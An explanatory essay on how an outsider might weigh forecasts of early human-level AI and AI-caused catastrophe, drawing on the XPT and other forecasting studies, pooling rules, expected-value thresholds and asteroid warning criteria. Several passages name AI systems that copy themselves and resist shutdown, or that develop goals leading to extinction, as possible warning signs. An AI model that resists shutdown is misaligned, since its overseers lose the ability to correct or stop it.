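Forecasts of catastrophe have common sources too. The XPT gave its participants a list of seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI, and four of them were exactly 5%. One participant recalled that perhaps an eighth of their group had taken a well-known calculation by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith and changed the numbers. Forecasters who do this add some judgement of their own, but any mistake in how Carlsmith divided up the problem will affect all their forecasts.

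*Why should I have opinions about AI timelines*, a March 2026 LessWrong post, argues that deferring to forecasters damages the evidence everyone else uses, because surveys and prediction markets are only as good as the independence of the people in them. The writer had half-seriously considered assigning a forecaster to each side of a die, rolling it and adopting that forecaster's timeline, since all six knew more than the writer did. This would be harmless if one person did it, but if everyone did, a survey of thousands would contain only six opinions. The writer also notes that nobody can defer neutrally, because choosing superforecasters, company leaders or professors requires a judgement about what makes a forecaster good.

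The post recommends learning the arguments, which is more than most outsiders can do. They can still defer without doing this damage if they don't present the result as their own opinion. Forecasters can help by saying what they thought before taking other people's views into account. A commenter on *Broad timelines* gives probabilities close to that initial view "to avoid deference cascades", but admits that after years of conversation with other forecasters it is hard to separate from a view that takes theirs into account.

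### Four months of argument in the XPT

In the later stages of the XPT, experts and superforecasters tried to persuade each other about the risk of catastrophe. The organisers offered prizes for persuasive written reasons. They also rewarded people for predicting what others would forecast, a method called reciprocal scoring, because nobody could collect a prize after extinction. The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. The figures for AI come from experts on AI. The figures for all causes come from experts on the various risks, and the Forecasting Research Institute reported them with the first results.

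| By 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humans within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | 3% | 0.38% |
| Any cause kills more than 10% of humans within five years | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

Estimates differed much more within each group than between the group medians. Excluding answers of zero, the highest superforecaster estimate of extinction from AI was about 100 billion times the lowest, so the superforecasters' median of 0.38% doesn't represent a shared view. Nearly all the AI experts' estimates fell between one in a thousand and near certainty.

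Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views. They think this would be strange if the participants were carefully weighing evidence, but less strange if they were looking for support for what they already believed, as people may do when no result is likely to embarrass them. They point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated other people's long-run forecasts.

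The second finding shows a real error, because the organisers could check those guesses at the time. It shows that these people misjudged their fellow participants, but not that they misjudged AI. The first finding is weaker evidence of bias, because anyone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only once it is much more capable than people would also give low figures for the near future and high ones for later.

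Participants also faced practical obstacles. They had 59 questions to discuss, mostly in written comments, and several said that effort had faded by the time the two sides met. The forecasts closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but when the institute went back to a few participants in May 2023, most didn't want to change their answers.

### What divided the 22

Because the tournament had spread people's attention so thinly, the institute tried again with fewer people and one subject. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this project, which is the one Ezra Karger discussed on the 80,000 Hours podcast. In April and May 2023, 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking, partly by video. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all domain experts. Staff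 at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism community had suggested them. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

By the end, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. An existential catastrophe here means either extinction or a collapse from which humanity doesn't recover for a million years. The concerned group's drop owed little to the sceptics. Six of its members lowered their estimates, and three of them cited as a reason the attention that politicians and the public had started paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

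The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Neither does the arrival of powerful AI, at least by the end of the century. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the concerned group gave 88%. They disagreed about what happens next. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. Rosenberg and colleagues list four disagreements behind this:

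- how soon AI will far exceed humans in everything that matters;
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction;
- whether killing every human would be hard even for an advanced AI;
- how well society will respond to the danger.

A more basic difference was that the two groups started from different reference classes. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. No experiment can show which class AI belongs to. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems.

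The participants looked for "cruxes", questions with an answer by 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best asked whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. They also describe what a useful crux might look like for a concerned person whose estimate starts at 25%. She has a one in five chance of getting an answer that lowers her estimate to 6.2%, and otherwise it rises to 29.7%. Even after the reassuring answer, her estimate would be about 50 times the median sceptic's.

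Questions about progress in AI's abilities are very useful for judging early arrival, but they were mostly weak cruxes for catastrophe, meaning that their answers would do little to resolve the disagreement. So an outsider shouldn't expect the next big result in AI to settle the question of catastrophe.

### Whose side to take

One reason to side with the superforecasters is their measured skill at handling probabilities. Another is that extinction depends on war, politics and logistics as much as on software, and AI researchers have no special knowledge of the first three. The sceptics' distrust of long arguments is also reasonable. If an argument has six steps, each independently 80% likely to be right, there is only about a 26% chance that all of them are.

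The case for the experts is that the superforecasters' skill may not carry over to AI. In the XPT, the experts were closer on AI progress, though not more accurate overall. One superforecaster who took part wrote that many of the others suspected recent advances in AI were just hype. It is also risky to wait for a demonstration before judging a danger if the first clear one might come too late to help.

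The experts' better record on AI progress gives only limited support to their estimate of extinction. When the organisers asked superforecasters to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, their median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.38% to 1%. So if superforecasters were simply too slow to expect AGI, correcting for that with their own figure still leaves them below the experts' 3%. The rest of the gap comes from disagreement about how dangerous AGI would be, which the benchmark results don't test. Among the XPT's experts, those with better short-run records didn't give clearly higher or lower estimates of extinction. More accurate members of the public tended to give lower estimates, but the public did so much worse overall than the experts and superforecasters that we can't infer much from this about which of those two groups is right. An outsider therefore has no good reason to ignore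 either group. Both samples were also unusual, and the experts included many more people from effective altruism.

### Average the probabilities or the odds

If Rosa won't choose a side, she needs a pooling rule, a way to turn several probabilities into one. The choice matters a great deal for the 22 participants, because 20% is 167 times 0.12%:

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (20% + 0.12%) ÷ 2 | 10% |
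| Geometric mean of odds | √(0.25 × 0.0012), turned back into a probability | 1.7% |
| Multiplied odds, if both groups started at 1% | 0.25 × 0.0012 ÷ 0.0101, turned back into a probability | 2.9% |

The arithmetic mean is appropriate when one of the two groups has judged the evidence correctly and Rosa has no idea which. There is then a 50% chance that she should believe 20% and a 50% chance that she should believe 0.12%. The formula that averaged Martin's figure with her own relies on the same reasoning.

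The geometric mean of odds fits a case where both groups read the same evidence with some random error. If one group's odds are too high by some factor and the other's are too low by a similar factor, the errors cancel when we multiply the odds and take the square root. Multiplying the odds without taking the square root fits a case where the groups have separate evidence, which hardly describes people who spent eight weeks reading the same background material. The result of that method also depends on the probability each group started with. If both had started at 0.1%, the combined probability would be 23%.

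Weatherson's main objection to both kinds of average is that, as in the doctor's case, they would keep Rosa at 10% after she heard from Martin and Elena, even if their evidence was completely separate. This is much less of a problem when two groups have already heard each other's arguments and still disagree.

He also reports an older objection to the arithmetic mean, which is that the result depends on whether you average before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose something happens that is ten times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. The concerned group goes from 20% to 71% and the sceptics from 0.12% to 1.2%, for an average of 36%. But if Rosa averages first and then updates her 10% on the same evidence, she gets 53%. The geometric mean gives about 15% in either order.

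Rosa can repair the arithmetic mean by changing the weights. The concerned group thought a catastrophe more likely, so they gave the new event a higher probability than the sceptics did and deserve more trust after it happens. Bayes' theorem raises their weight from 50% to about 73%, and both routes then give 53%. The objection therefore applies to someone who never changes the weights, but not to someone who is unsure which group is right and keeps learning.

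The two rules treat a minority very differently. Suppose Rosa gives the concerned group a weight of only 10%. The arithmetic mean is still about 2.1%, because the group's 20% forecast adds 2 percentage points however low the sceptics' forecasts are. The geometric mean of odds falls to 0.2%. To get the arithmetic mean below 1%, she would have to weight the concerned group at less than about 4.5%, which means being more than 95% sure that they are wrong.

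That persistence is sensible if the minority may have understood something that the others missed, but it also lets one careless person who answers 100% add a percentage point to the average of a hundred people. The geometric mean has the opposite weakness, because a single answer of zero brings the whole result to zero (unless someone else answers 100%, in which case it is undefined), and some superforecasters in the XPT did answer zero. The median resists both kinds of extreme answer, but it doesn't reflect how high a worried minority's answers are, whether that minority is 49% of the group or one person. This is partly why the AI researchers' answers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey had a median of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment and a mean of 16.2%, both of which are accurate summaries.

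When forecasts are close together, the choice of averaging rule hardly matters. For the XPT's 3% and 0.38%, the arithmetic mean is 1.7% and the geometric mean of odds is 1.1%. For the 22 participants, the arithmetic mean seems better because the two groups differ in their basic assumptions about how the world works, and there is no reason to expect those differences to cancel out as random errors do. Equal weights are much harder to defend, since the organisers chose 11 people for each side and a different choice would have given a different average.

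Averaging forecasters' probabilities gives a better estimate of the chance of early arrival than averaging their dates. Suppose one forecaster gives human-level AI a 60% chance of arriving by 2030, with a median of 2029, and another gives it 10%, with a median of 2050. The medians average to about 2040, which makes arrival by 2030 seem remote, but the average probability of arrival by 2030 is 35%.

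Rosa can also give some weight to her own estimate, as long as all the weights add up to 100%. Suppose she thinks there is a 0.5% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. If she gives the concerned group a weight of 10%, the sceptics 30% and herself 60%, her new credence is 2% + 0.04% + 0.3%, or about 2.3%. Most of that comes from the concerned group, even though she gives it the least weight, so she should think hardest about whether 10% is the right weight for it.

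## Decide what a live possibility calls for

Rosa now puts the chance of human-level AI by the end of 2028 at about 1% and the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 2.3%. Someone who tells her that an outcome "can't be ruled out" may only want her to keep an open mind, or may want a new law. For either outcome, she still has three separate decisions to make, each with its own threshold: whether to stop ruling it out, whether to spend time learning more about it, and whether to make sacrifices to prepare for it.

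### When to stop ruling an outcome out

The American philosopher William James, in *The Will to Believe*, calls a hypothesis "live" if it seems like a real possibility to the person hearing it, and "dead" if it doesn't. The claim that the Mahdi, a redeemer in Islamic tradition, had come was dead to James's American audience but live to many Arabs of his day, even if they didn't follow the man who claimed to be the Mahdi. James measures liveness by willingness to act, so a chemist who spends a year testing a hypothesis believes it to that extent, whatever he says about it.

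A summary on Princeton University's website, also titled *The Will to Believe*, describes a live hypothesis as one that a person might seriously come to believe after looking into it. That definition is too strict for Rosa, who may have reason to prepare for an outcome she never comes to expect. James's own test suits her better, but it only describes how people react. He admits that prejudice, imitation and social pressure make many hypotheses dead for us, so Rosa needs a test that doesn't depend on her reaction.

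Philosophers of knowledge have asked when a person may ignore a possibility. A visitor to a zoo seems to know that the striped animal in front of her is a zebra, although she can't rule out a cleverly painted mule. *Possibilities Regained* (Piazza and Dolcini, 2020) restates David Lewis's explanation, which is that a person knows something if her evidence eliminates every possibility in which she is wrong, except those she may properly ignore. One of Lewis's rules is that she may not ignore a possibility to which she gives, or ought to give, enough credence. How much is enough depends on the stakes, so a juror has to consider possibilities that a newspaper reader can ignore.

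Gardiner's *Relevance and Risk* develops this approach as a rival to measuring evidence by numerical probability. It is attractive for AI catastrophe, where few people trust the numbers. But we still have to decide how remote a possibility must be before we may ignore it, and a rough number helps with that. No precaution can prevent more than the whole loss, so a precaution is worth at most the probability multiplied by the loss. If an outcome would cost Rosa $100,000 and she gives it a one in a million chance, complete protection is worth ten cents and she can ignore the risk. At 0.2%, complete protection is worth $200, which is enough to justify a little thought.

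### When to pay for preparation

Most precautions prevent only part of a loss, and they cost something. An action is worth taking if:

**p × e × L > C**

Here *p* is the probability of the loss if she doesn't act, *e* is the share of the loss that the action prevents, *L* is the size of the loss and *C* is the cost of acting.

Suppose Rosa is about to buy a house. If human-level AI arrives by the end of 2028, she expects to lose her job, sell in a hurry and lose $100,000. She considers two precautions:

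- She could keep her savings where she can reach them instead of locking them up for three years. This would cost her $150 in interest and prevent 20% of the loss, because she could pay the mortgage for a few more months.
- She could buy a smaller flat with a much smaller mortgage. She likes it less than the house, by an amount she puts at $3,000, but it would prevent 80% of the loss.

| Credence | Value of accessible savings (cost $150) | Value of the smaller flat (cost $3,000) |
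|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $40: not worth it | $160: not worth it |
| 1% | $200: worth it | $800: not worth it |
| 5% | $1,000: worth it | $4,000: worth it |

Each precaution becomes worthwhile at a credence equal to its cost divided by e × L, which is 0.75% for the savings and 3.75% for the flat. Rosa's credence was roughly 0.2%, 1% or 5%, depending on whether she put the chance that Martin's forecast reflected evidence she lacked at 1%, 10% or 50%. If she can't decide between 10% and 50%, she should still keep her savings within reach, and her doubt affects only the decision about the flat.

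The values in the table are correct only if Rosa would certainly lose her job to human-level AI. Employers may be slow to use it, so she might put her chance of losing her job by then at only 50%. That would halve every value in the table. The savings would no longer be worthwhile at 1%, and neither would the flat at 5%.

Rosa could also lose her job for reasons unconnected with AI. If the chance of that in the same period is 4%, and she would lose the same $100,000, that risk alone makes the savings worth $800 and the flat worth $3,200. She should then take either precaution even if human-level AI is impossible. Many sensible preparations for early arrival are also worth making for ordinary reasons, and for those she doesn't need to settle whether her credence should be 1% or 5%.

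(The rule treats a loss of $100,000 as a hundred times as bad as a loss of $1,000. For someone who would lose her home it may be much worse than that, and she should increase *L* to match.)

### When to spend time learning more

Learning usually comes before preparing, but its value depends on what Rosa might do differently afterwards. Suppose she puts the chance at 1% and would therefore buy the house. She thinks a weekend of reading has a 20% chance of raising her estimate to 5% and an 80% chance of lowering it to practically zero. At 5%, she would buy the flat instead, which is worth $4,000 to her and costs $3,000, so she would gain $1,000. The reading is therefore worth 20% of $1,000, or $200, which might justify the weekend but not a month.

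If nothing Rosa could read would move her estimate past 3.75%, reading won't help her make this decision. Even if something could, the reading may be worth less than an easy precaution. She can move her savings in ten minutes, so she has little reason to study AI first.

James distinguishes choices a person can avoid from those she can't. In his example, someone choosing between going out with an umbrella and without one can avoid the choice by staying at home. Rosa can't avoid her choice that way, because if she puts off thinking about AI until after she has signed for the house, she has chosen not to buy the flat. Waiting makes sense only if better information will arrive before she has to commit.

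### An asteroid with a 3% chance of hitting Earth

Astronomers have written thresholds for exactly this kind of decision. Two groups endorsed by the United Nations, the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), agreed on them years before any asteroid crossed them. SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* (2018) lists three:

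| Action | Chance of impact | Size | Time until impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN issues a warning | Over 1% | Over 10 metres | Any |
| Authorities start planning on the ground | Over 10% | Over 20 metres | Within 20 years |
| SMPAG starts planning space missions | Over 1% | Over 50 metres | Within 50 years |

SMPAG calls the 1% warning level a compromise between alarming people too often and warning them too late. It sets a lower probability threshold for planning space missions than for planning on the ground, partly because missions need a long lead time. By the same reasoning, Rosa should start a preparation that takes years at a lower credence than one she can finish in a week.

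On 27 December 2024 a telescope in Chile detected 2024 YR4, an asteroid 40 to 90 metres across that had passed Earth two days earlier. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025) reports that three centres, run by NASA, the European Space Agency and an Italian group, separately calculated a chance of about 0.05% that the asteroid would hit Earth in December 2032. By 27 January all three agreed that the chance had passed 1%, and on 29 January the International Asteroid Warning Network sent its first warning outside an exercise.

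The chance was then 1.3%. IAWN wrote in the warning that further observations could raise it to a couple of tens of percent but would more likely bring it back below 1%. We should expect that pattern from a well-calibrated estimate, which must equal the average of the probabilities that might follow. The chance of its ever reaching 20% was therefore at most about 1 in 15.

On 18 February NASA's centre put the chance at 3.1%, while the other two said 2.8% and 2.3%. It fell to 1.5% the next day and 0.28% the day after, according to Sky at Night Magazine. On 24 February IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) put it at 0.004%, or 1 in 26,000. (Observations a year later also ruled out a collision with the Moon, as IAWN's *2024 YR4* reports.)

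The chance rose without anyone having made a mistake. We can picture the asteroid's possible positions on the day of the potential impact as a strip 77 Earth-widths long, with Earth somewhere in it. If every position is equally likely, the chance of a hit is 1 in 77, or 1.3%. Better observations shorten the strip. If it shrinks to 32 Earth-widths and Earth is still inside, the chance rises to 3.1%. If the next observation leaves Earth outside, the chance drops to almost nothing.

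The thresholds also left room for judgement. 2024 YR4 met the conditions for planning a space mission, but on 5 February SMPAG decided to wait until late April or early May, when the asteroid would fade from view. Borzych explains that waiting would lose little time, and that by then astronomers would have all the data they could get until 2028. SMPAG had good reason to wait because it knew when the next observations would come and that they would probably settle the question.

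AI forecasters have no such schedule. No agreed body has said what action a given credence in human-level AI should trigger, or who should take it. The three asteroid centres used the same laws of physics, and even at the peak their highest estimate was only about a third above their lowest, whereas the two sides in the Forecasting Research Institute's project with 22 people ended with estimates that differed by a factor of 167. Unlike an asteroid's path, the development of AI also depends partly on how people react to the forecasts.

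An outsider can still copy one part of the astronomers' method by setting thresholds before the news arrives, rather than deciding how worried to be when already alarmed. Rosa has written hers down, at 0.75% and 3.75%. When she reads an alarming article, she can ask whether it moves her estimate past either figure.

### Tiny chances of enormous losses

If *L* is large enough, p × e × L can exceed any cost even when *p* is extremely small. Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced in 2007, illustrates this problem. Suppose a stranger asks Rosa for $10 and promises to use magic powers to save a quadrillion lives in another universe in return. She gives his story a one in a trillion chance. By simple multiplication, the $10 saves an average of 1,000 lives, so she should pay. If she lowers her credence, he can promise more lives. Critics of AI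 forecasting worry that talk of extinction works the same way.

Narayanan and Kapoor point out in AI as Normal Technology that some people count all the humans who might ever live as part of the loss from extinction. With a loss that large, preventing extinction would always be everyone's top priority, however unlikely extinction was. They compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is rational because even a tiny chance of eternal happiness outweighs anything a believer gives up.

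The comparison with the mugger fits only some arguments about AI. Rosa's choice between the house and the flat is an ordinary insurance problem, with a credence of a few per cent and a possible loss of $100,000. Arguments about extinction don't need astronomical numbers either, since a 1% chance of losing the eight billion people now alive is an expected loss of 80 million lives. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that even a 1% risk to billions of people would have drastic implications for policy, so they want to know what the 1% is based on. That is a fair demand, but they are objecting to a badly supported probability, which is a different problem from the mugger's use of a tiny one.

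The mugger also gives Rosa no reason to think that paying him helps. Another magician might save two quadrillion lives if she refuses. The same argument supports incompatible demands, which is a better reason to reject Pascal's wager than the one James gave. He noticed that the Mahdi could promise the same infinite happiness to anyone who accepted him instead, but he thought the wager failed on his audience because the belief it asked for was dead to them. In terms of the action rule, Rosa can't tell whether *e* is positive or negative. Before she gives money to reduce the risk from AI, she should likewise ask why this particular use of the money would make a catastrophe less likely.

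Philosophers have not agreed on what to do when a tiny chance of a vast benefit passes these checks. In practice, Rosa can calculate the credence at which an action becomes worthwhile and ask whether she could tell if her own credence is higher or lower. She can argue sensibly about whether it is above 0.75%. But nobody can distinguish a one in a billion chance of catastrophe from a one in a trillion chance, so if a decision depends on the difference, she should make it on other grounds.

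### Refusing arguments that you can't assess

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Scott Alexander gives a reason for ignoring strange arguments even when they seem right. As a young man he read the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky and found him obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals and found them obviously correct, then the replies to the rebuttals, and so on. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks, who were nearly as convincing and contradicted one another. He concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments about ancient history from bad ones, and that he should stop trying.

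He reasons that if false arguments in a field convince him as often as true ones, being convinced has a Bayes factor of 1 and shouldn't change his mind. He thinks that for most people, most of the time, acting on every argument they can't answer would be a disaster, because swindlers and extremists have good arguments too. Rosa is in much the same position when she reads a clever essay about why AI will kill everyone, or why it can't.

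But Alexander still accepted the views of archaeology professors, who were almost unanimous that Velikovsky was wrong. Rosa can't dismiss early human-level AI or catastrophe in the same way, because the relevant experts haven't dismissed either. Her credences also depend little on arguments about AI that she can't follow, because she reached them mainly by asking who the forecasters were, how well they had done before and how much they agreed.

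Deferring to respectable opinion can also be dangerous. A law student who commented below the essay had studied the history of eugenics and found very convincing legal and scientific arguments for compulsory sterilisation. In Buck v. Bell in 1927, every US Supreme Court justice accepted compulsory sterilisation except Pierce Butler, who dissented without giving a reason. An outsider who refused to support it because it seemed monstrous would have done better than one who trusted the experts.

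This suggests using Alexander's caution mainly where an action is drastic or hard to undo. If Rosa can't assess an argument, she risks little by keeping her savings within reach because of it, but much more by leaving her job or supporting violence. Alexander goes further and says that, on ancient history, he would refuse to admit even the slightest possibility that the unorthodox argument was right. Taken literally, that is a credence of zero, which no later evidence could raise. He seems to recognise the problem, because he is glad that some people take strange ideas seriously. Without them, he says, nobody would discover that a basic belief was wrong and spread the idea until ordinary people would consider it.

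### When a government acts on a forecast

Rosa can buy a smaller flat for reasons that nobody else accepts, because she bears the consequences, but a government's decisions affect other people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in AI as Normal Technology that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. An official who wants to ban the open release of AI models, for example, has to explain the danger to the companies and users who would lose by it. Citing a 3% forecast doesn't explain the danger if the forecasters can't explain the number themselves.

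They have no such objection to forecasts that companies or individuals use for their own decisions. They would also let governments use forecasts of AI milestones, for example to prepare for economic disruption, because forecasters can show skill at predicting milestones and the resulting policies restrict people less. For extinction risk, they want governments to choose policies that suit a wide range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

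Molly Hickman, who worked for Metaculus and earlier for the Forecasting Research Institute, replied that policymakers can't avoid estimating the risk, since calling it "negligible" is also an estimate, only a less clear one. Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on AI development to increase the danger, and they recommend policies that suit a range of estimates. Hickman asks how much the restrictions would increase the danger and which range of estimates the policies should suit.

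Both sides have evidence that people misunderstand statements of risk. Narayanan and Kapoor mention Lina Khan, who as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission called herself an optimist about technology because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. They think forecasters turn vague fears into numbers, which officials then turn back into vague fears. But words may be worse. Khan's critics could at least see from her number how likely she thought doom was. In a study Hickman cites, 23 NATO officers gave very different probabilities for the same everyday phrases, such as "highly likely".

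Hickman's best example in favour of forecasting is the Russian invasion of Ukraine. Metaculus users gave it a 34% chance in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headlined "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on 24 February. A government could have used those forecasts well before it could have proved to its citizens that Russia would invade. However, states have invaded their neighbours many times before, and the forecasters learned within weeks whether they were right. The example therefore gives more reason to trust forecasts of unusual political events than forecasts of extinction.

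Hickman is right that governments need estimates of the risk, but that doesn't answer the argument about coercion. A government can use an unexplained 3% as a reason to investigate, as IAWN used 1% as a reason to point more telescopes at an asteroid. Investigating costs little and forces nobody to do anything. If the investigation finds evidence that officials can show the public, they have a reason for stricter measures that doesn't depend on trusting a forecaster. But clear evidence could come too late. One reader commented below Narayanan and Kapoor's essay that policies should also help if the risk is high, and a measure that is harmless when the risk is negligible may be far too weak when it isn't.

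Applying the action rule to a government shows how much depends on *e*. Take an imaginary country of 50 million people whose government will pay up to $5 million to save a life. By that standard, losing everyone would be a loss of $250 trillion. It considers an inspection programme that costs $100 million and would prevent one in 10,000 of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen, and a ban on advanced AI that costs $200 billion:

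| Chance of catastrophe | Value of inspections | Value of a ban that prevents 1% of catastrophes | Value of a ban that prevents 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $50 million | $5 billion | $50 billion |
| 1% | $250 million | $25 billion | $250 billion |
| 5% | $1.25 billion | $125 billion | $1.25 trillion |

The inspections are worth their cost whether the chance of catastrophe is 1% or 5%. Whether the ban is worth its cost depends as much on how well it works as on how likely catastrophe is. If it prevents only 1% of catastrophes, it isn't worth its cost even when the chance is 5%. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions would make things worse, *e* is negative, and a higher chance of catastrophe strengthens the case against the ban. Yet the surveys mostly cover the chance of catastrophe and hardly ever cover how much a particular policy would reduce it.

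Another reader points out a related problem. An asteroid forecast leaves out human action, so officials know it gives the risk if they do nothing. Forecasts about AI usually include the forecaster's guess about what people will do. Suppose a sceptic gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance because he expects governments to intervene, and would otherwise say 2%. Anyone who quotes his 0.1% as a reason not to intervene is using the wrong number. The reader concludes that probabilities are useless here, but survey organisers could largely fix the problem by asking for two probabilities, one with a given policy and one without it. The difference between them is p × e, the quantity used in the rule.

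These difficulties matter less for Rosa's preparations for early arrival, because she can judge fairly well how much a smaller mortgage would help. They matter more for catastrophe. Almost nothing she can buy would protect her from extinction, so her own *e* is close to zero unless she works on the problem, gives money or votes. Governments can do much more about it, but they have to justify their actions to people who disagree.

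### What should change the estimate later

Rosa should decide in advance which observations would change her mind. The same news can matter a great deal for early arrival and very little for catastrophe:

| Observation | Human-level AI within a few years | Catastrophe caused by AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI improves as fast on untidy real work as on tidy tests | Raise | Raise slightly, as there would be less time to make AI safe |
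| Outside researchers with full access confirm METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed | Raise | Raise slightly, for the same reason |
| The gap that Naam reports between tests and real work keeps widening | Lower | Lower slightly |
| AI systems copy themselves and resist shutdown when nobody has set them up to do so | Little change | Raise |
| Methods of controlling AI keep working on much more capable systems | Little change | Lower |

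How much she changes her estimate should depend on how much an event surprises her. Hickman imagines one person who gives AI-caused extinction a one in a million chance and another who gives it 10%. Then a cyberattack that uses AI shuts down the American power grid for a day. The first person had given this a 1% chance and the second 80%, so the first should change their estimate of extinction much more. Hickman raises the first person's estimate to one in a thousand, which is too much. When something with a 1% chance happens, it can make another claim at most 100 times as probable, so that estimate can rise to at most one in 10,000. But Hickman is right that the size of the change shows what each person had expected.

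A deadline that passes is also evidence. The AI Futures Project gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to outperform top experts at virtually everything would arrive before 2028. Suppose Rosa took this forecast as 50% and trusted it exactly as much as another that gave 2%. If 2027 ends without such a system, her trust in the higher forecast should fall from 50% to about 34%, so she should trust that group less but not ignore it. She should also lower the probability she gives to human-level AI by the end of 2028, because less time remains. If she had spread her 1% evenly over 2027 and 2028, it would be about 0.5% after the first year.

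A few years without a catastrophe are only weak evidence that the risk is low, because even worried forecasters expect most of the danger later. Someone who gives catastrophe a 20% chance by 2100 might put only 1 percentage point of that before the end of 2030. If 2030 ends without one, her estimate should fall only to about 19%.
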